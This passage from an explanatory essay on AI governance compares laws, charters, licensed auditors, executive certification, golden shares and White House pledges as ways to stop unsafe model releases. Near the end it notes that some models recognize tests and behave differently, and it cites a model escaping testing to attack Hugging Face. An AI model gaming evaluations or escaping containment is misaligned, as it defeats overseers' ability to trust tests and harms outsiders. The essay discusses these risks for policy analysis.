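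Karpf's best argument is that evaluators invited by Anthropic lack the power of bank supervisors, whom banks accept in their offices because the government requires it and can impose large fines. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the company's backers pay them more, they may become too friendly. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

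Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. An evaluator that earns an average of $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to keep that client happy. A law could reduce this problem by having a public body choose evaluators and collect their fees from developers.

### The administration's objection

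President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared that the United States would lose its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's developers are in the position of company C in the example. If they ignored American limits and caught up, the United States would have given up its lead and the world might be no safer.

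This is a serious objection to a long slowdown by one country. It is weaker against a short delay if the American lead is large, as Alberto thinks it is, and it hardly applies to a rule that developers must secure their test computers. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping also criticized Amodei's proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

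The administration also objects to differing state laws and wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, argues that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answers that states must stay free to respond to new dangers. He objects to a proposal to block some state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" at a debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

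The elections of November 2026 weakened the administration's position. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models. But Trump can still veto a bill, and Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majorities required to override him.

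### Who authorized them to decide for everyone?

The people who make a rule may have no right to impose it on others, even if the rule is wise. Nobody outside Anthropic voted for its founders or its trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter object to such guardians mainly because investors can't replace them, but the public can't either.

Elected officials have a better claim than companies to set the rules, because voters can remove them and courts can strike down what they do. Strine says that "humans must set the rules, not corporations." Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and argues that slower progress in AI would leave more time for public debate.

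American voters seem to want a say over AI. In an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of respondents said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, though some may have been thinking more about electricity bills than about rogue agents. But people in Kenya or Brazil, whom a dangerous model could also harm, have no vote in American elections. International agreements would give some of them a voice through their own governments.

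McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that governments could become the most dangerous actors if they enter an AI arms race, because they would have little reason to restrain technology they wanted for their armies. The Decoder describes a tension in Amodei's June essay, which presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny.

Company rules can help restrain government officials. Anthropic could not have refused to assist with mass surveillance if the law had required it to do whatever the Pentagon asked. But founders with enough power to refuse a bad order can also refuse a good one, such as an order to stop a dangerous test, and voters can't remove them for it.

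Dividing power among public bodies avoids some of this problem. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If he is right, a president who wanted fewer limits on AI could not remove California's without Congress or the courts. Courts can also protect companies, as they partly did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, where the company's charter could not have protected it.

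## How can law and company rules be combined?

Governments can combine law with company rules in at least five ways. They can reward developers for accepting private inspectors, hold named executives responsible for safety, favor companies with suitable charters, take a seat or a veto inside a company, or negotiate pledges with companies. Most of the evidence on how well these designs work comes from other industries, such as banking and steel.

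### Private inspectors with public licenses

Ball opposes a central AI regulator and proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies to inspect developers. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its safety standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for negligence or similar wrongs. A reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developer would lose this protection.

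Developers might all choose the most lenient inspector. To prevent this, Ball proposes that when the commission revokes an inspector's license, every company that inspector certified loses its protection from lawsuits. Suppose companies A and B share a lax inspector, which loses its license after B's model causes a disaster. A could then be sued too, so it has a reason to choose a stricter inspector from the start. But if one inspector had certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to punish so many companies for one failure.

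The protection would cover only misuse by customers. A developer would still be liable if a model escaped from a test and harmed outsiders, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack.

California considered a similar bargain in SB 813. One early version gave certified developers a defense against claims for injury or property damage. Under the next, courts would only presume that the developers had taken reasonable care, and a victim could try to disprove it, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later dropped the presumption as well. Under the final law, signed on September 9, 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and no developer has to hire an inspector (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

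This protects victims' right to sue but gives developers little reason to volunteer for certification. Suppose a developer faces $100 million in claims and has a 50 percent chance of losing, and certification would cost it $10 million. Complete protection would save it $50 million on average. If an audit only cut its chance of losing to 45 percent, it would save $5 million on average, which is less than certification costs.

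The state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the state judges whether the applicants are competent and independent. An earlier version of the law would have had a commission publish both minimum and advanced standards for AI audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell the audits it covers without registering, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules or refer them to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft also barred them from working there for 12 months afterward. That ban would have done more to stop auditors from being lenient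 with a future employer.

SB 813 lets a developer pay its own inspector, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Credit rating agencies worked on similar terms before the 2008 financial crisis. American regulators recognized certain agencies and relied on their ratings, but the sellers of securities chose which agency to hire and paid its fee. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

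An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. California could have copied this by assigning inspectors itself. But rechecking an AI safety test would be harder than rechecking a pollution reading, because experts still disagree about what to test.

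### Executives who answer by name

None of the three state AI laws makes a particular executive responsible for safety. British banking law has made individual managers responsible for specific areas of a bank since 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that bank leaders had avoided blame for the financial crisis by sharing responsibility too widely. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities and needs a regulator's approval to take the job. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

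In a 2020 evaluation by one of the regulators, about 95 percent of firms surveyed said the regime had improved people's behavior. That is weak evidence, because firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. Penalties have been rare. In 2023 the regulator fined a former chief information officer of TSB about £82,000 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. It had to prove only that he had done too little to check that a supplier was ready, not that he meant any harm. A similar rule could apply to a research chief who didn't check whether a test environment was secure.

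In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires executives to certify their company's financial reports. To convict an executive, prosecutors must prove that they knew a report was false, which is hard. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under this rule, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

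The Sarbanes-Oxley Act seems to have changed conduct, but not always for the better. The accounting researchers Cohen, Dey and Lys found in 2008 that companies afterwards relied less on accounting choices to make their profits look better and more on changes to the business itself, such as cutting research. Such changes are usually legal and harder to detect. If AI executives had to certify that every model had passed its tests, some might choose easier tests.

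The FTC used both methods in its 2019 settlement with Facebook. The settlement required an independent privacy committee of the board, whose members Mark Zuckerberg could not remove on his own. He also had to certify every quarter that the company was following the order. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of violating the order, citing an outside assessor who had found serious gaps in its privacy program. The company disputed the accusation. The order gave the FTC an assessor's findings that it might not otherwise have had, but there is little sign that Zuckerberg's certifications prevented the gaps.

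For AI, a useful certificate might state that the board has received the results of every failed safety test. This would help directors like OpenAI's in 2023, who had stopped trusting what their chief executive told them. But an honest chief executive could still release a dangerous model with the board's approval.

### Contracts and licenses that depend on the charter

Governments could also reward companies for having protective charters. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest giving such companies preference for government contracts, more freedom in designing required tests, or access to valuable patents and trade secrets held by a separate organization. At the extreme, only companies with an approved structure could develop AI. Like American national banks, they would need a federal charter, which a regulator could revoke if they behaved unsafely.

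A licensing rule would stop domestic rivals from gaining an advantage by having no safety structure, though they could move abroad. Favoring companies that have one when awarding government contracts is weaker, because a company can turn the contracts down. If the government offered $1 billion of business to any developer that gave an outside body a veto over releases, a developer with $40 billion in revenue might refuse because it expected the veto to cost it more.

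Conditions on government contracts have changed how companies behave. From 1965, an executive order required federal contractors to take active steps against discrimination in hiring. The economist Conrad Miller found that the Black share of a company's workforce rose after it became a contractor and kept rising after it stopped being a contractor. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A charter clause could outlast a similar policy change if the company needed an outsider's consent to remove it.

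The government would also have to keep checking the structures it rewarded. Anthropic's trust, for instance, still elects directors, but its position changed when the company gave its founders most of the general vote. A contract could require advance notice of any such change and let the government end the preference. But officials might use their purchasing power to weaken safeguards, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

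### A government seat or veto

McDonnell and Rozenshtein also propose that the government appoint one or a few directors of an AI company, but never a majority. These directors would learn about problems early and have some say in decisions. The idea resembles a *golden share*, which gives a government a veto over certain decisions. Other scholars have proposed golden shares for the largest banks.

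The United States obtained a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the steelmaker. To get approval for the deal, the companies gave the government the share, which pays no dividends but lets the president appoint a director. US Steel also needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production abroad or close certain plants. That September, US Steel was going to stop supplying steel slabs to a plant in Illinois, but it dropped the plan after the commerce secretary warned that the president would use his veto, according to The Wall Street Journal.

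No court case could have worked so quickly. A similar share in an AI developer could require the government's consent to release a model that had failed a safety test. But how well the veto protects the public depends on how cautious its holder is. US Steel's charter gives the power to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and a president who wants faster AI development could consent to every release. An independent agency might be a safer holder, though a president could still try to influence it.

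Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders whoever appoints them, so a director appointed by the government couldn't simply follow the president's orders or pass on every company secret. McDonnell and Rozenshtein mention board observers as an alternative. An observer has no vote but could alert regulators if the company agreed in advance to let observers share what they learn.

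### Pledges made with the White House

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor to check it again, and report the results to an independent board committee.

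All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text leaves legislation for later: "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Some companies were already taking some of the steps.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies met officials on December 3 and agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and said they "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it's much harder to check whether the auditor is any good. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, calls this a giant loophole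 and asks who will audit the auditors. The accord's main steps also don't include stopping a release after a bad audit.

General law might give companies' pledges some force. When seven companies made safety pledges to the Biden White House in 2023, an unnamed FTC official said breaking a public commitment could count as a deceptive practice, according to Voonze's *OpenAI, Google and other companies sign White House pledge over AI risks*. The same reasoning could apply to a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor.

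The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Congress could reduce this risk by making the standards compulsory. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and independent evaluation.

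Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the accord by promising outside evaluators lasting access to their work. Anthropic has hired Accenture for five years, but it's unclear whether OpenAI has any evaluators in place. An evaluator inside the company could learn of a failed test the same day, while an auditor who visits once a year might learn of it months after the release. But no known term lets the evaluators stop a release, and the company that hires them could decline to renew their contract.

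### One promise, written five ways

Suppose a developer promises, "We will not release a model that fails this safety test." The test gives a model 100 chances to break into a copy of a hospital's network, and the model fails if it succeeds more than five times. The developer or a government could write the promise in any of these forms:

- **Internal policy:** "We will not release a model that fails the hospital test."
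- **Charter clause:** "The corporation has no power to release a model that fails the hospital test, as set by the Safety Institute. Any change to this clause requires the consent of the holder of the safety share."
- **Term agreed with an attorney general:** "The company will send the attorney general all test results 14 days before a release. It will pay $50 million for each day that it offers a model that failed."
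- **Contract with a hospital chain:** "If the company releases a model that failed the hospital test, the customer may cancel and recover a year's fees."
- **Statute:** "No large developer may release a model that fails a test on the agency's list. The penalty is up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue."

The Safety Institute and the safety share are hypothetical, but Delaware law lets a charter refer to an outside body's decisions in this way. The institute could therefore update the test without a stockholder vote.

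| Form | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | Executives | Executives | The company; California, if the promise is in the framework that SB 53 requires | Discipline for staff; up to $1 million under SB 53 |
| Charter clause | Founders, or the board and stockholders | The board and stockholders, with the safety shareholder's consent | Stockholders, including the safety shareholder; the attorney general in some cases | A court order against the release; perhaps damages from directors who knowingly broke the clause |
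| Attorney general's term | The company and the state | Both together, and a judge if the term is part of a court order | The attorney general | $50 million a day |
| Contract | The company and the customer | Both together | The customer | A lost customer and a year's fees |
| Statute | The legislature; an agency chooses the tests | The legislature; the agency for the tests | The agency or attorney general | Up to 3 percent of revenue |

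Now suppose a new model breaks into the network nine times. A rival will release a similar model next week, and the chief executive doesn't want to wait.

If the promise is only an internal policy, the chief executive can raise the limit from five to ten that afternoon. SB 53 gives the company 30 days to publish the change, and that deadline would probably fall after the release.

The charter clause is much harder to avoid. The safety shareholder can refuse to amend it and can ask a Delaware court to stop the release. But the shareholder has to learn about the failed test first, and the chief executive might argue that a slightly altered model is a new one that has not failed the test. The clause should therefore require a new test after every significant change to the model.

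An attorney general would receive the result two weeks before the release, which would leave time to go to court. But a state needs legal leverage over a company to obtain such a term. California could ask for one in a settlement of its lawsuit against OpenAI, but it has no similar suit against Anthropic.

The hospital chain has good reason to want the test, because its own network could be the next target. It might still keep quiet if it wanted the new model badly enough, so the contract could also give other hospitals a right to enforce it. The chain couldn't copy the state's penalty of $50 million a day, because courts usually refuse to enforce a payment far larger than the customer's likely loss.

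Only the statute binds the rival as well. If the rival's model also fails, neither company can release first, so the chief executive has less reason to hurry. A fine at the EU's rate of 3 percent could also cost a large developer more than it would gain by releasing early. The statute still depends on an agency that knows which tests matter and finds out when a model fails one.

### Which combination works best?

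The statute and the charter clause complement each other. The statute removes much of the competitive pressure on a cautious board, and the charter clause would still apply if Congress overrode the state's law. A company could also set a stricter limit in its charter than the law required, perhaps two successful break-ins instead of five.

Neither law nor company rules work if the chief executive hides test results. An embedded evaluator could report every failure directly to the agency and the safety shareholder, and the research chief could certify that the reports were complete. The agency, not the developer, should choose and pay the evaluator, as the Gujarat experiment suggests. Staff who reported a hidden failure would also need legal protection.

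The internal policy would still help with dangers that the agency had not yet added to its list, because executives can change the policy within a day.

This combination could also block a safe model. The copy of the hospital network might contain a flaw that no real hospital has, or the model's ability might help defenders more than attackers. The agency and the safety shareholder could jointly grant exceptions and publish their reasons. Letting the chief executive grant them would defeat the purpose. Requiring joint approval would delay some useful models, and companies would reasonably object if each decision took months.

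### What would still go wrong?

A ban on releases does not prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Extending the promise to "release or use" would help with a model that already writes the company's code. But the company has to run a model to test it, so the law would also need rules for testing, such as keeping the test computers off outside networks. SB 813 may not help much, because the criteria for its inspectors refer to a model "in operation", which might not include one still in development.

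A company determined to use a model in secret could also hide it from the evaluator. Protected whistleblowers are probably the best defense against this, but they have to know about the project and be willing to risk their careers.

A model that passes the test may still be unsafe. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble the test, and some models can recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Evaluators can keep some tests secret and change them often, but they can't be sure a model will behave the same way outside the tests.

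None of the five forms can make key staff stay. If a board refused to release the model, the company's researchers could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable. The statute's test would still apply if they moved to another large developer, but a statute with a revenue threshold like SB 53's might not apply to a start-up they founded. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover the start-up sooner, but it would also burden small companies that have done nothing wrong.

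Foreign competitors are the hardest to regulate. A country can ban their untested models from its market, but it can't easily inspect their laboratories without their governments' help. If a foreign developer lets anyone download its model, a ban on sales will not keep it away from criminals.
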